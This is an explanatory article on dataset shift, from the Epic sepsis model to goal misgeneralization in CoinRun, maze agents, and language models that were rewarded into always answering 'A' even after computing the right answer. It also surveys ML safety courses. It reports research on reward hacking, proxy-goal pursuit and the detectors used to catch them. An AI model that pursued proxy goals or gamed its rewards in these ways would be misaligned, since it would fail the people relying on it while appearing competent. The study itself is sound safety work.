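These numbers don't show how much of the failure was due to dataset shift. Epic developed the model on about 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, and defined sepsis by billing codes. One of the Michigan researchers said in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, and that the two groups differed over the definition and timing of sepsis. A model can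 predict billing codes well but the onset of illness badly, even at the same hospital in the same year, and monitoring its inputs wouldn't reveal the difference.

The model's performance also varied by hospital. It did worse at those with more sepsis cases, more patients with several conditions and more cancer patients, according to the follow-up study described in the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports that the model's AUC ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83 across outside evaluations.

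Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in November 2022. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026), the first version used the same fixed coefficients everywhere, while the second is a set of decision trees trained on local data, with a clinical definition of sepsis. Local training addresses differences between hospitals, and the new definition addresses the dispute over billing codes.

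*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026) tested the second version on 227,091 hospital stays in four American health systems. The model's AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92, much better than Michigan's 0.63, although the hospitals and methods differed. But performance still varied considerably between institutions, and most alerts were false. The study advises hospitals to validate the model locally and to silence some alerts.

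A model with a good AUC can still raise many false alarms because most patients don't have sepsis. The result can also depend on how researchers combine a patient's scores. The model produces new scores throughout a patient's stay, and many studies judge each patient by the highest one. If a patient without sepsis has a 5% chance of a false alert each day, and the days are independent, the chance of at least one false alert in ten days is about 40%.

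### Causal graphs and shift-stable models

Adarsh Subbaswamy and Suchi Saria, who helped write the letter, have also worked on training models to avoid such failures. They use causal graphs to identify which relationships are likely to change, then build "shift-stable" models that don't depend on them.

Kellis teaches a sepsis example from their work. Sepsis affects both a patient's vital signs and whether a doctor orders a laboratory test, and the result depends on the patient's condition. With D for demographics, S for sepsis, V for vital signs, O for whether a doctor ordered the test and L for its result, the graph corresponds to

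p(D, S, V, O, L) = p(D) p(S|D) p(V|D, S) p(O|D, S) p(L|O, S).

If hospitals differ only in when doctors order tests, only p(O|D, S) changes.

Suppose two hospitals each have 1,000 patients, and 10% of them have sepsis. A test gives a high result for 75% of patients with sepsis and 15% of the others. Doctors at the first hospital test only the patients they suspect have sepsis, who include 80% of those with it and 10% of those without. About 60 patients with sepsis and 13.5 without it get a high result, so the chance of sepsis after a high result is 82%. The second hospital tests everyone, so 75 patients with sepsis and 135 without it get a high result, and the chance is 36%.

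A model trained at the first hospital would predict more than twice the true risk at the second. Dropping the information about who got a test isn't enough, because having a result still shows that a patient was tested. One of Subbaswamy and Saria's methods, "graph surgery", removes p(O|D, S) from the calculation and keeps the rest. In this example it gives a risk of 36% at both hospitals.

That answer is right for the second hospital but too low for the first, where the doctors' suspicion is useful evidence. A shift-stable model gives up some accuracy in familiar conditions to fail less badly elsewhere. It is stable only against the changes its designers included in the graph. COVID-19 changed p(V|D, S), a term this example holds fixed, by giving fevers to patients without bacterial sepsis.

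### What regulators and journals recommend

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) addresses manufacturers of AI medical devices rather than individual clinicians. Its December 2024 guidance on "predetermined change control plans" lets a manufacturer seek advance approval for specific updates, such as retraining, if it explains how it will make and test them. This makes it easier to respond to an expected shift, but an unexpected one may require a change the plan doesn't cover.

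In January 2025 the FDA issued draft guidance that covers a device's whole life, including plans for monitoring its performance after release. That September, it asked the public how to measure performance in real use and what should trigger a response. Huyen and Kästner leave these same questions partly to an engineer's judgement.

Medical journals have published more detailed proposals. *Sustainable deployment of clinical prediction tools* (2024) recommends combining preventive, preemptive, responsive and reactive approaches to maintaining a model. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* (Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) focuses on harmful shifts, a sensible way to limit alert fatigue. *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts* (2025) examines whether changes in intensive care data can give early warning of changes in model performance. Such warnings would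 be useful where outcomes take months to arrive, although they can miss concept shift.

### What each profession has to judge

Engineers are asked to judge populations, which involves choosing what to measure, deciding whether a change is real and harmful, and selecting the data for a new model. Clinicians are asked to judge whether a prediction makes sense for an individual patient and whether something about their hospital has changed. They may know about a new treatment or test months before its effects show up in the engineers' data.

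However, a single clinician sees too few cases to detect most changes in accuracy. If sepsis became half as common at Michigan while the first model's detection and false alarm rates stayed the same, the share of alerts that were correct would fall from 12% to about 6%. The chance that a clinician's next eight alerts would all be false would rise from 36% to about 61%, so eight false alerts in a row would be weak evidence of a shift. A committee that collected hundreds of outcomes could detect the change easily.

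Engineers and clinicians also receive different training. Kaestner and Vasilescu's Carnegie Mellon course (2025) includes designing infrastructure to detect data drift as a learning goal. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* (2026) argues that clinicians should be able to interpret validation statistics and check suppliers' claims, but reports that these skills are seldom required or tested.

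Clinicians also need to know patients' outcomes to interpret their disagreements with a model. A sepsis alarm is most useful when it is right about a patient the clinician thought was well, but at the time it looks the same as a false alarm. A hospital that recorded only disagreements could switch off a model because it caught cases that staff had missed.

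## How does goal misgeneralization relate to covariate and concept shift?

Hospitals and companies that monitor a model mostly look for wrong predictions. A system that takes actions can also fail by skilfully pursuing the wrong goal, as in the experiment where the coin was moved.

### The moved coin

Langosco and colleagues ran this experiment in CoinRun, a game in which an agent starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns points only for reaching a coin, which is worth 10. They trained agents on 100,000 computer-generated levels with the coin always beside the right-hand wall, then tested them with the coin at a random accessible place. The agents still handled the obstacles, but they ran past the coin to the end of the level.

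"Move right" and "go to the wall" would both explain this behaviour, so the experimenters made the end wall permeable. The agent reached the wall in 114 cases and carried on through it every time. But the part of the agent that estimates future reward gave its highest estimates just before the wall, and a visible coin made no clear difference to those estimates. The agent had therefore learned two different proxy goals, neither of which was getting the coin.

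The failure became much rarer when 2% of the training levels had a randomly placed coin. In a replication by Shah and colleagues, agents trained with the coin anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level learned to collect it wherever it was. But a little variety wasn't enough in a maze game where the goal was a piece of cheese near the upper right corner. Langosco and colleagues' agents kept relying on location unless the cheese could appear across a fairly large area during training.

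The success rate alone can make an agent that ignores the coin look like one that pursues it badly. *CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar trained agent that got the moved coin in 59.13% of 50,000 levels. A policy that moved or jumped to the right at random got it in 55.50%, because the coin was often in its way. The trained agent's small advantage could come entirely from avoiding monsters and not getting stuck. In one level it kept jumping against the end wall with the coin in view behind it.

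### Two functions that fit the training data

Shah and colleagues explain that when two functions fit the training data equally well, which one training produces depends on the learning algorithm's built-in preferences (inductive biases) and on chance, such as the network's random starting point. If the two functions pursue different goals, *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls the situation "goal-environment ambiguity".

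Shah and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralization also requires the model to be capable of the intended task in the test setting. They provisionally count a model as capable if a developer could quickly tune it to do the task. Langosco and colleagues' definition doesn't include this condition.

The main example in Shah and colleagues' paper is an agent that has to visit coloured spheres in an order that changes each time. In training, a partner bot often visits them in the right order, and the agent learns to follow it. When the experimenters flipped the agent's view vertically, it got stuck near the top of the map, an example of capability misgeneralization. When they replaced the partner with an "anti-expert" that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed it competently and kept collecting penalties. It scored far worse than a random agent, even though its inputs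 included the penalties.

### Which kind of shift is it?

Let x be a CoinRun level, including the coin's position, and y the right way to play it. Moving the coin is covariate shift because it changes how often each x occurs but not which y is right for a given x. The game still gives 10 points for the coin and nothing for the wall. It would be concept shift if the experimenters had kept the same levels and rewarded something else.

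Whether the moved coin is covariate shift or concept shift depends on what counts as the input, as it did for the sepsis model that had no information about COVID-19. Suppose an agent could detect only whether it was at the end wall. Being there always brought a reward in training but usually doesn't in the test, so the moved coin is concept shift for this agent.

The anti-expert case is also harder to classify. The agent can't see the correct order directly, and the partner's path, which used to reveal it, is now misleading. Before the first penalty, this is concept shift from the agent's point of view, and even an ideal agent might start by following the partner. After a penalty, the agent has evidence that the partner is wrong, and Shah and colleagues intend it to start exploring then.

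Knowing the type of shift isn't enough to predict the type of failure. In their conference slides, Langosco and colleagues compare moving the coin in CoinRun with changing the contrast of the images. Only the second change makes the agent incompetent. Both are covariate shifts, since neither changes the right way to play a level.

The agent can also cause the shift itself. Shah and colleagues trained one agent to collect apples in 25-step episodes while monsters chased it. Monsters were almost always present in these episodes, and shields protected the agent from them. In 200-step episodes, the agent often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields it no longer needed, so it collected fewer apples. An agent trained on 100-step episodes didn't have this problem, because it had met situations without monsters.

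### Reweighting the levels

If the moved coin is covariate shift, importance weighting should in principle correct for it. Suppose that levels where the coin is away from the wall make up 0.1% of training and 90% of deployment. They get a weight of 0.9/0.001 = 900, and the other levels get 0.1/0.999, or about 0.1. With 10,000 training levels, the effective sample size is

10,000² / (10 × 900² + 9,990 × 0.1²) ≈ 12,

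because ten levels supply 90% of the total weight. If 2% of training levels had a moved coin, the weight would be 45 and the effective sample size about 250. But at 2%, Langosco and colleagues' agents had already improved greatly without any weights.

If no training level has the coin away from the wall, there are no such levels to upweight. The covariate shift assumption still holds, but it is no use by itself, as Ben-David objected in the 2009 volume.

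However, the training data don't have to cover every target level. In Shah and colleagues' replication, the coin was never in the left four fifths of a training level, so those positions had no importance weight either. The agents still learned to collect coins there. The training levels only had to include enough cases where going to the coin differed from going to the wall.

### Would a detector notice the coin?

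An OOD detector might not flag a level with a moved coin, since coins, walls and platforms all appeared in training. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested this on 1,000 levels in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*. Whenever a detector's score was high enough, an expert agent trained on levels with moved coins chose the next action.

Five of the detectors measured how unsure the agent was about its next action, much as maximum softmax probability does for a classifier. They helped, but they mostly called the expert when the agent had already reached the far wall, and rarely when it met the coin. Two others applied Deep SVDD to either the game's images or the agent's internal features. These did better, but only about as well as calling the expert at random, which beat all five uncertainty detectors.

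Trinh and colleagues trained two detectors on the test levels, which a real developer couldn't do, to find out what a better detector could do. The one that used the game's images called the expert in 11.4% of time steps when the coin was visible and never when it wasn't. The one that used the agent's features called the expert in 6.1% of time steps when the coin was visible and 13.4% when it wasn't, and tended to do so near ledges. The images therefore contained the necessary information, but the agent's features apparently left out the coin. If so, the moved coin is covariate shift in the images but concept shift in the features, like the bad mapping in domain adaptation that gave matching features opposite labels.

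Armstrong and colleagues used unlabelled target data instead. Their algorithm, ACE, compared images from 50 new levels with the training data and produced two candidate rewards, which corresponded to reaching the coin and reaching the right-hand end of the level. A person then looked at a typical image for each and chose the coin reward. After further training on this reward, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels. An agent that pursued the average of the two rewards, without the person's choice, got it in 65.42%.

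This resembles the domain adaptation example, where a single target label showed whether reweighting would be perfect or disastrous. It is hard to produce the right two candidates, and ACE is proprietary.

### Proxy-distinguishing shift

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, define a kind of distribution shift specifically for goal misgeneralization. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy best for the proxy goal is also best for the true goal. It is C-distinguishing if some policy best for the proxy goal falls more than C short of the best possible return on the true goal. In a "proxy-distinguishing distribution shift", C-distinguishing levels make up a share α of training and a larger share β of deployment, and all other levels are non-distinguishing.

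Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and training finds some policy whose average return is within ε of the best. Their first theorem is that if α ≤ ε, this policy may pursue the proxy and fall short by more than βC in deployment. Such a policy loses nothing on non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 on each distinguishing level, so its average loss in training is at most α. With α = 0.1%, β = 90% and C = 0.5, it loses at most 0.001 in training but more than 0.45 in deployment.

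Their second theorem is about training against an adversary that chooses the levels, which recalls the game against a feature-deleting adversary in the 2009 volume. The adversary tries to maximize the policy's regret,

regret = best possible return on the level − the policy's return.

An agent that can see the whole level could in principle play every level perfectly, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy within ε of this minimum has regret of at most ε on every level, and therefore on average over any mixture of levels, whatever the values of α and β.

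For this to work, developers must be able to train on distinguishing levels and give correct rewards there. In a simulator, that may only require generating more levels. The theorem doesn't help if every level available before deployment is non-distinguishing.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested both kinds of training in three maze games. Ordinary training on randomly sampled levels led to goal misgeneralization until distinguishing levels made up about 10% of training in two games and 1% in the third, so the 2% that helped so much in CoinRun is not a general rule.

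Training against an adversary usually needed fewer distinguishing levels than ordinary training to prevent the failure. The most flexible adversary prevented it in all three games even when only one training level in 100,000 was distinguishing, but this adversary was given the best possible return for each level. When it had to estimate that return from the best one achieved so far, training against it did worse than ordinary training in the most complex game. The estimates were biased because high returns were hard to achieve by chance in that game's distinguishing levels.

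### Language models that always answer A

Mathematics questions can produce a similar failure in language models. Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026), in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, rewarded models for choosing the right answer from four options, but made option A right in every training question. They then shuffled the options for testing. This is covariate shift, because the right answer to a given question with its options in a given order stays the same. Importance weights can't correct it, because no training question had B, C or D as the right answer.

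Every reward was correct, so checking the training labels would not have revealed the problem. Qwen2.5-1.5B got about 26% of the shuffled questions right and chose A 99% of the time. When its training questions were shuffled too, it got 67% right. Llama 3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 82% to 31%, but larger Qwen models remained accurate.

An accuracy of 26% is close to guessing, but some models could still do the mathematics. In one example, Qwen2.5-3B correctly calculated a price difference of $2, which was option D, but answered A. Another language model classified about 66% of Qwen2.5-3B's responses as correct reasoning with a wrong choice. A stricter check of the last number in the reasoning found only 19%, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

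Mishra and colleagues then trained the affected models on shuffled questions, but this only partly repaired some of them. In two of three runs, Qwen2.5-1.5B still answered A to about 84% of 50 questions on other subjects.

Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, deliberately built a more extreme case. They labelled identical questions either "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B", and taught a small model to respond as either "Alice", who answered questions labelled A and refused those labelled B, or "Bob", who did the reverse. At first the model used each name about half the time. They then rewarded correct answers to A questions only. Accuracy on A questions rose from 40% to 63%, while accuracy on the same questions labelled B fell from 40% to zero. This drop occurred because the model had almost entirely stopped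 responding as Bob, not because it had forgotten the answers.

Their mathematical model of this process gives one reason why training may favour one of two policies with the same score. Let wᵢ be the share of the time that a model follows policy i, rᵢ that policy's average reward, and R the average reward over all policies. Training changes the policy's logit at a rate of

wᵢ(rᵢ − R).

Suppose an agent initially goes right 50% of the time, goes to the coin 30% of the time and wanders the remaining 20%. In training, the first two policies earn 1 and wandering earns 0, so R = 0.8. The rates are 0.10 for going right, 0.06 for going to the coin and −0.16 for wandering. Going right therefore pulls further ahead of going to the coin, even though both earn the same reward. Real networks don't contain a fixed list of policies, so the model is only an idealization.

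Another of their constructed models shows that developers can retrain a model every year in response to drift without improving its answers for the following year. Its questions were marked with years from 2024 to 2027. Training on 2025 questions improved its answers for 2025 but not for 2026 or 2027, and further training on 2026 questions still did not improve its answers for 2027.

### Is it a separate kind of failure?

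Shah and colleagues call goal misgeneralization a "strict subset of generalization failures", and much of the evidence supports treating it as ordinary OOD failure. One can also describe some image classifiers as having misgeneralized goals. Developers found that a skin cancer classifier was more likely to call a lesion malignant if the photograph included a ruler, and Shah and colleagues suggest that one could say its goal was to detect rulers. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* attributes the simple game examples to spurious correlations between the reward and features of the environment. More varied training data, a standard remedy for such correlations, also worked in CoinRun.

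Langosco and colleagues nevertheless consider goal misgeneralization "a natural category", with its own causes and problems. Describing a system by its goal is useful if this helps predict what it will do, and there is some evidence that it does. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to find objects of particular colours and shapes in mazes, then gave them new mazes containing pairs of objects. They gave each object a score s for each agent and modelled the probability of choosing object A over object B as

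1 / (1 + e^(−(s_A − s_B))).

The 24 objects form 276 pairs, so such a simple model would not fit an agent that behaved erratically. In 89.7% of the pairs held out from fitting, the scores correctly predicted which object an agent would choose more often.

It is harder to predict which goal an agent will learn. Shape generally influenced Brown and Young's agents more than colour did. But in one of Langosco and colleagues' mazes, colour had more influence on an agent trained to find a yellow line, which usually chose a yellow gem over a red line.

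The main argument for treating goal misgeneralization as a separate category is that greater competence can make it worse. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* argues this for an agent that plans better but has a biased estimate of reward. The anti-expert experiment supports the argument, since an agent that moved at random would have collected fewer penalties. CoinRun does not support it, because the score can't fall below zero and a more competent agent gets further through the level, where it is more likely to hit the coin by accident. Competence is harmful only if pursuing the proxy does damage, rather than merely failing to achieve the intended goal.

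Classifiers can have this problem too. If every cat and dog label flips, a classifier that was 95% accurate does worse than guessing. But the classifier only outputs wrong labels, while an agent can keep using its skills to pursue the wrong goal.

It can also be unclear whether a case counts as goal misgeneralization. If CoinRun agents' features leave out the coin, a developer might not be able to quickly tune the agents to collect it, which would make this a capability failure under Shah and colleagues' definition. The language models that worked out the right number and then chose A are a clearer example, because getting the number right showed that they could do the mathematics.

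The distinction matters most when a developer decides how to fix a system. A developer who blames the missed coins on a lack of skill might train the agent on harder levels with the coin still at the end. The agent would probably get better at reaching the wall, but this training would not teach it to pursue the coin instead.

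## Do machine learning safety courses teach shift as a safety problem?

AI safety courses present dataset shift as one of several ways a system can cause harm. Some organize the subject around two papers that list open problems.

### Shift as a cause of accidents

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) uses a cleaning robot to illustrate five research problems about accidents, which it defines as harmful behaviour that a system's designers did not intend. Side effects and reward hacking come from a badly chosen objective, and a third problem comes from objectives that are impractical to check often. Unsafe exploration and distributional shift can cause accidents even when the objective is correct. Under distributional shift, for example, a robot that learned to clean factory floors with harsh chemicals might ruin office furniture with them, or wash a pet with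 soap because it has never met one before.

They were particularly worried about silent failures. For example, an agent running a power grid might wrongly detect a shortage in one region with high confidence, send more power there and overload the grid. A safety check can also be a trained model, such as one that decides whether a robot's route is clear, so one shift can make both the system and the check fail. They therefore wanted models to perform well on new distributions and to detect when they were performing badly.

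The paper covers the statistics of shift in some detail. It objects to the covariate shift assumption mainly because nobody can test it without target labels. Assumptions such as label shift are usually easier to test. In the spam example, 56% of spam and 12% of legitimate email is long, so under label shift the share of long emails must stay between 12% and 56%. If it rises to 60%, label shift can't be the whole explanation. No change in the share of long emails could rule out covariate shift.

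Amodei and colleagues also discuss estimating a model's error on unlabelled target data, which is possible if one assumes that different sources of error are independent. For example, suppose three spam filters make independent mistakes. If pᵢ is the accuracy of filter i, two filters agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their rate of agreement is

aᵢⱼ = pᵢpⱼ + (1 − pᵢ)(1 − pⱼ),

which rearranges to

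2aᵢⱼ − 1 = (2pᵢ − 1)(2pⱼ − 1).

If filters 1 and 2 agree on 74% of emails, 1 and 3 on 66%, and 2 and 3 on 62%, then

(2p₁ − 1)² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64,

so filter 1 is 90% accurate, and the others are 80% and 70% accurate. But accuracies of 10%, 20% and 30% would produce the same agreement, so this method can't detect that every label has flipped. It also fails if the filters share a mistake. If all three relied on the sender's domain and the spammers moved to a new one, the filters would still agree, and the estimate would be close to 100%.

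A system that detects a shift still has to respond to it. It could ask a person, but there may be no time, or it may be unclear what to ask. An agent has more options than a classifier, such as moving closer to someone it can't hear properly. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues knew of no work that combined methods for acting cautiously with methods for detecting failures under shift.

Goal misgeneralization doesn't fit neatly into this scheme. Amodei and colleagues describe shift as a case where the objective is correct and a system with perfect beliefs would behave well. The reward in CoinRun was also correct, but an agent that had learned to head for the wall would run past the coin even if it knew where the coin was.

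### Robustness, monitoring and alignment

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) revised the 2016 paper's list and divided it into four areas. Robustness means withstanding unusual events and attacks. Monitoring means identifying hazards. Alignment means giving models the right objectives and getting them to pursue those objectives safely. Systemic safety covers the wider setting, such as cybersecurity. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes this as a broader view of safety than the 2016 paper's.

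In this scheme, withstanding shift comes under robustness, while OOD detection and calibration come under monitoring. Hendrycks and colleagues discuss wrong goals under both robustness and alignment. Under robustness, they mention "competent errors", such as a digital assistant that knows how to book flights but chooses the wrong destination. Under alignment, they warn that a system may not pursue the objective its designers wrote down, because the subgoals it creates along the way can take over. Their conclusion explicitly connects wrong goals to shift, saying that extreme events could make a system "misgeneralize and pursue incorrect goals" even if its objective is well designed.

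These remarks take up only a few sentences of the paper, and their brevity is partly deliberate. Dan Hendrycks explained in the Alignment Newsletter that the paper was for machine learning researchers, so it avoided the term "AGI" and kept existential risk implicit. It used systems theory to introduce the idea that a trained model may have its own objective, because its authors expected this to convince more people. In the newsletter, he wrote more directly that agents which become unreliable in new conditions "could start heavily optimizing the wrong thing".

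### The Center for AI Safety's course

Hendrycks also created the Center for AI Safety's *Introduction to ML Safety*, a free online course for people who already know deep learning. According to *Skill up in ML for AI safety*, an advertisement for a run with teaching assistants, the course takes five hours a week for eight weeks. The table follows a copy of the course's *Schedule* but omits the introduction and conclusion.

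| Part | Lectures | Topics related to shift or goals |
|---|---|---|
| Safety engineering | Risk decomposition, accident models, black swans | Rare extreme events |
| Robustness | Adversarial robustness, black swan robustness | Mismatch between training and test data |
| Monitoring | Anomaly detection, uncertainty, transparency, trojans, emergent behaviour | Unfamiliar inputs, calibration, proxy gaming |
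| Alignment (later "Control") | Honest models, power aversion, machine ethics | Human values |
| Systemic safety | Decision-making, cyberdefence, cooperative AI | None listed |
| Existential risk | Arguments, possible hazards, safety and capabilities, natural selection | Deceptive alignment |

The lecture on "black swans", rare events with extreme effects, covers multiplicative processes, which can produce such events. Suppose ten factors each either double or halve the damage from an accident, with equal probability. In about 1% of accidents, at least nine of the factors double the damage, and these accidents cause 38% of all damage. A random sample of 100 accidents has about a one in three chance of containing none of them, so a developer could easily underestimate the risk.

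This is not dataset shift, because the distribution has not changed. More data from the same source would eventually include the worst accidents, whereas data that arrives after a shift may not resemble the old data, however much of it was collected. The lecture on black swan robustness still covers both problems, and its optional readings include WILDS and ImageNet-C.

The anomaly detection lecture teaches maximum softmax probability, outlier exposure and the usual measures of detector performance. Hendrycks and colleagues' paper, which students read in the first week, gives the safety reasons for this work. A detector can warn human operators of a hazard early, or trigger a fail-safe policy while someone investigates. The paper compares the operators of future AI systems to those of nuclear power plants and aircraft carriers and, like Huyen, warns about alert fatigue. Calibration matters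 too, because people need to know when to override a model.

Students learn less about the statistics of shift than they would from the 2016 paper, which is optional reading. The schedule doesn't include covariate shift, label shift or importance weighting, and the reading list for one eight-week run has nothing on the theory of domain adaptation. Students on that run chose two of four coding assignments, so they could skip the one on anomaly detection by choosing adversarial robustness and machine ethics.

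### Where the course puts wrong goals

The course breaks risk down as

risk = vulnerability × exposure to hazards × hazard.

Robustness is supposed to reduce vulnerability to hazards, monitoring to reduce exposure to them, and alignment to reduce the hazards themselves. In a post students read for the course, Hendrycks defines alignment as reducing hazards that come from models "pursuing the wrong goals", and robustness as reducing vulnerability to hazards "from sources other than the model itself". The CoinRun failure involves both kinds of hazard, since the coin was moved by something outside the model and the model pursued the wrong goal.

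The formula suggests that halving vulnerability would halve the risk, whatever the model's goals, but greater competence can make a wrong goal more harmful.

The course also uses the "Swiss cheese" model of accidents, in which each layer of protection has holes but several layers together stop most accidents. Three layers that each miss 10% of accidents let only 0.1% through if their misses are independent, but 10% if they all miss the same accidents. Shared misses can happen with goal misgeneralization. In CoinRun, the agent's internal features apparently left out the coin, so a detector that relied on those features was likely to miss it too.

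Langosco and colleagues' paper on goal misgeneralization was a late addition to the course. A reader of *Announcing the Introduction to ML Safety course* suggested making it a core reading for the lecture on emergent behaviour. One of the organizers replied that it probably belonged in a lecture they hadn't finished, but added it to the emergent behaviour lecture for the time being. In the later eight-week run, it was still an optional reading for that lecture, listed last of six.

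The paper fits awkwardly in this lecture, which is largely about "proxy gaming", where a model exploits an imperfect reward, but the reward in CoinRun was correct. One of the lecture's methods, comparing an agent's behaviour with that of a trusted agent, could still help. But the two would behave much alike in the original training levels, so the developer would also need levels with the coin somewhere else.

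The course's designers planned to cover the gap between the objective written for a system and the one it pursues more fully than they did. The syllabus lists "intrasystem goals" under control, but the schedule has no lecture with that title. In a copy of the *Intro to ML Safety course notes*, the entry "Intrasystem Goals or Power Aversion" is marked "not started", as are the notes on emergent behaviour. The notes on black swan robustness and anomaly detection exist but need revision.

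### Other courses

University lectures also tend to teach shift alongside robustness or uncertainty. A 2023 lecture at the University of Illinois lists robustness, monitoring and alignment as parts of AI safety, but puts domain shift under a separate heading, "generalization". A lecture from a 2024 deep learning course on MIT OpenCourseWare covers distribution shift together with adversarial examples. Carnegie Mellon University's *Safety*, part of the engineering course that Kästner's textbook accompanies, covers why robustness matters for safety and how to analyse hazards. An open workshop from The Carpentries Incubator teaches OOD detection under "Safety & uncertainty awareness", because a confident prediction about unfamiliar data could cause a critical failure in healthcare or an autonomous system.

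Other courses begin with alignment. BlueDot Impact's courses and the AI Safety Atlas, an online textbook, teach goal misgeneralization directly. The organizers of the Center for AI Safety's course recommended an earlier alignment course, Richard Ngo's AGI Safety Fundamentals, as the best conceptual overview. They designed their own course for people who wanted to do experimental research and might not already be worried about existential risk.

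Students can understand goal misgeneralization with little statistics, but they need more to judge a remedy. For example, a student who knew only the CoinRun result might not expect two of the maze games studied by Abdel Sadek and colleagues to need a much larger share of varied levels.

*Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (2025) could be useful reading for either kind of course. It matches specific causes of shift with specific safety problems. In some cases, a method for handling shift also serves a safety goal. In others, the shift problem and the safety problem are defined similarly enough that researchers can adapt methods for either one to the other.

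### What students learned

There is little evidence about what students learn from these courses, and there seems to be no published test of whether they can tell a wrong goal from a loss of accuracy. The Center for AI Safety's course was first tried in a summer programme. All the graduates completed an anonymous survey, and according to *ML Safety Scholars Summer 2022 Retrospective*, they said they got a lot out of the programme. But 90% of them had already had some contact with AI safety or with effective altruism, a movement that helped popularize concern about AI risk, so they were not typical machine learning students. The organizers considered the "real test" to be a later survey of what the students went on to do, which would measure their careers more than their understanding of shift.

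One participant, an oil and gas engineer who had never worked in machine learning, watched the lectures, looked through the review questions, and wrote a detailed review, *My Thoughts on the ML Safety Course*. They liked the course's use of established safety engineering, but doubted that methods tested on image classifiers would work for much more powerful systems. Thomas Woodside, who helped create the course, agreed that training on rotated images wouldn't align a future system, but thought such work could show what general robustness requires.

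The reviewer also couldn't see why the course separated robustness from alignment. If a model's goals carry over reliably to new conditions, they asked, why wouldn't it be aligned? They considered one answer, that the goals might have been wrong from the start, but still concluded that machine learning safety is mostly about one problem, "objective robustness failure".

Their examples were a classifier that fails to recognize cats in new photographs, a boat-racing agent that exploits a scoring bug, and an agent that goes to the corner of a maze instead of to the cheese. The classifier makes ordinary mistakes, the boat agent does what its reward encourages, and only the maze agent shows goal misgeneralization. More varied training data could help the classifier and the maze agent, but more races with the same bug would only reinforce the boat agent's exploit.

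## Do the texts on shift discuss what goal a model has learned?

The course reviewer's phrase, "objective robustness failure", is the term Langosco and colleagues used in an early version of their paper, before they adopted "goal misgeneralization" from Shah and colleagues. They wrote that earlier research on OOD generalization had "largely failed to distinguish" a wrong goal from a loss of capability, and this is true of most textbooks and surveys on shift.

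### What the texts contain

The table covers texts that are not about AI safety. Each row describes only the part named in the first column, because a contents list or an outline can't show that a subject is missing from the rest of a book.

| Text and part | Goals, rewards and agents | Goals a model has learned |
|---|---|---|
| Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues (2009), contents list | In no chapter title | In no chapter title |
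| Gama and colleagues (2013), outline of an adaptive system | Four parts, which store data, detect change, update the model and estimate its loss | Not among the four parts |
| Yang and colleagues (2021), list of tasks | Five tasks, all about finding unfamiliar inputs | Not among the five tasks |
| *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era* (2024), definition of the tasks | "Goal" means the shared aim of the same five tasks | Not among the five tasks |
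| *Dive into Deep Learning*, classic online edition, all of section 4.9 | "Reward" once, and a short paragraph on reinforcement learning | Not discussed |
| Tamang and colleagues (July 2025), all sections | Reinforcement learning in passing; "goal" and "objective" mean research aims or loss functions | Not discussed |

Tamang and colleagues mention an agent that replays past experience to avoid forgetting earlier tasks, but forgetting a task is a loss of capability rather than a change of goal. Their section on language models also lists failures of capability, such as misread syntax and incoherent text. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* includes a different kind of example, involving InstructGPT, which OpenAI trained to follow instructions. The model gave competent answers to questions its developers hadn't meant it to answer, such as how to commit crimes. A test of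 fluency alone would count these answers as successes. The paper's speculative explanation is that they came from goal misgeneralization and not from a badly chosen reward.

The passages in *Dive into Deep Learning* that come closest to this question are two stories about classifiers. In the first, a company trained a roadside detector on images from a game engine, which had drawn every roadside with the same texture. The detector learned the texture and failed in a real car. In the second, the US Army trained a classifier to find tanks in a forest, but it learned to tell trees with shadows from trees without them, because the photographs with tanks and those without were taken at different times of day. The book presents the tank story as fact, but *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) calls it the "tank legend" and cites a source whose title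 describes it as an urban legend.

### Shortcut learning

Geirhos and colleagues define a shortcut as a decision rule that works on held-out data from the training distribution but fails on other data where the intended rule would work. Their example is a small network trained to tell stars from moons. In training, stars were always at the top right or bottom left of the image, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network could have used shape, size (the moons were smaller) or location, and any of these rules would have worked on held-out images with the same layout. It learned location, and its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes could appear anywhere. If the experimenters had swapped the corners instead, a location rule would have been wrong every time.

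They also cite a classifier that seemed to detect pneumonia in X-rays. It had learned to recognize the hospital, for example from a metal token on the scan, and relied on how common pneumonia was there. Suppose two hospitals supply equal numbers of scans, and 40% of the scans from one and 4% from the other show pneumonia. A model that identified only the hospital would have an AUC of 0.76 on the combined scans, but 0.5 within either hospital.

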